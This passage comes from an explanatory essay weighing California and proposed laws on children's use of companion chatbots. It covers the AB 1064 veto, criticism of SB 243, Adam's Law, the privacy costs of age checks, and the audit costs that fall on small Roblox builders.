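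Another complaint is that broad laws end up banning children from useful tools. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, for this reason in October 2025. The bill would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct (DLA Piper, 2025). No one can rule that out for a language model, so his worry was reasonable. Children's advocates thought the law he signed instead, SB 243, was far too weak. In The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, James Steyer of Common Sense Media called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed pressure from large technology companies.

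Adam's Law is meant as a compromise between the two sides. It lets children use companion chatbots but requires limits, audits and parental controls, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher. A company's support doesn't prove that a law is weak, though large companies can usually afford audits more easily than smaller competitors.

Privacy advocates object that laws based on age force everyone to prove their age. Shoshana Weissmann of the Abundance Institute told S&P Global that mandatory checks often end in a request for government identification, which creates a security risk. This is a serious drawback, but a duty to label AI characters doesn't create it, because the platform can label Robin for everybody without knowing anyone's age. The option in Adam's Law to protect all users as children also avoids age checks.

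Cost is a stronger objection for small builders. A teenager who makes a Roblox game can write a notice, but she can't pay for an independent audit or test a label on 50 six-year-olds. Companies like Roblox and Epic could do the auditing and testing once and supply the result to every builder, as Epic already does with its default display. They could also prevent builders from removing the label from characters that use the companies' AI tools. Builders would have less to comply with, and children would see the same symbol from one game to the next.
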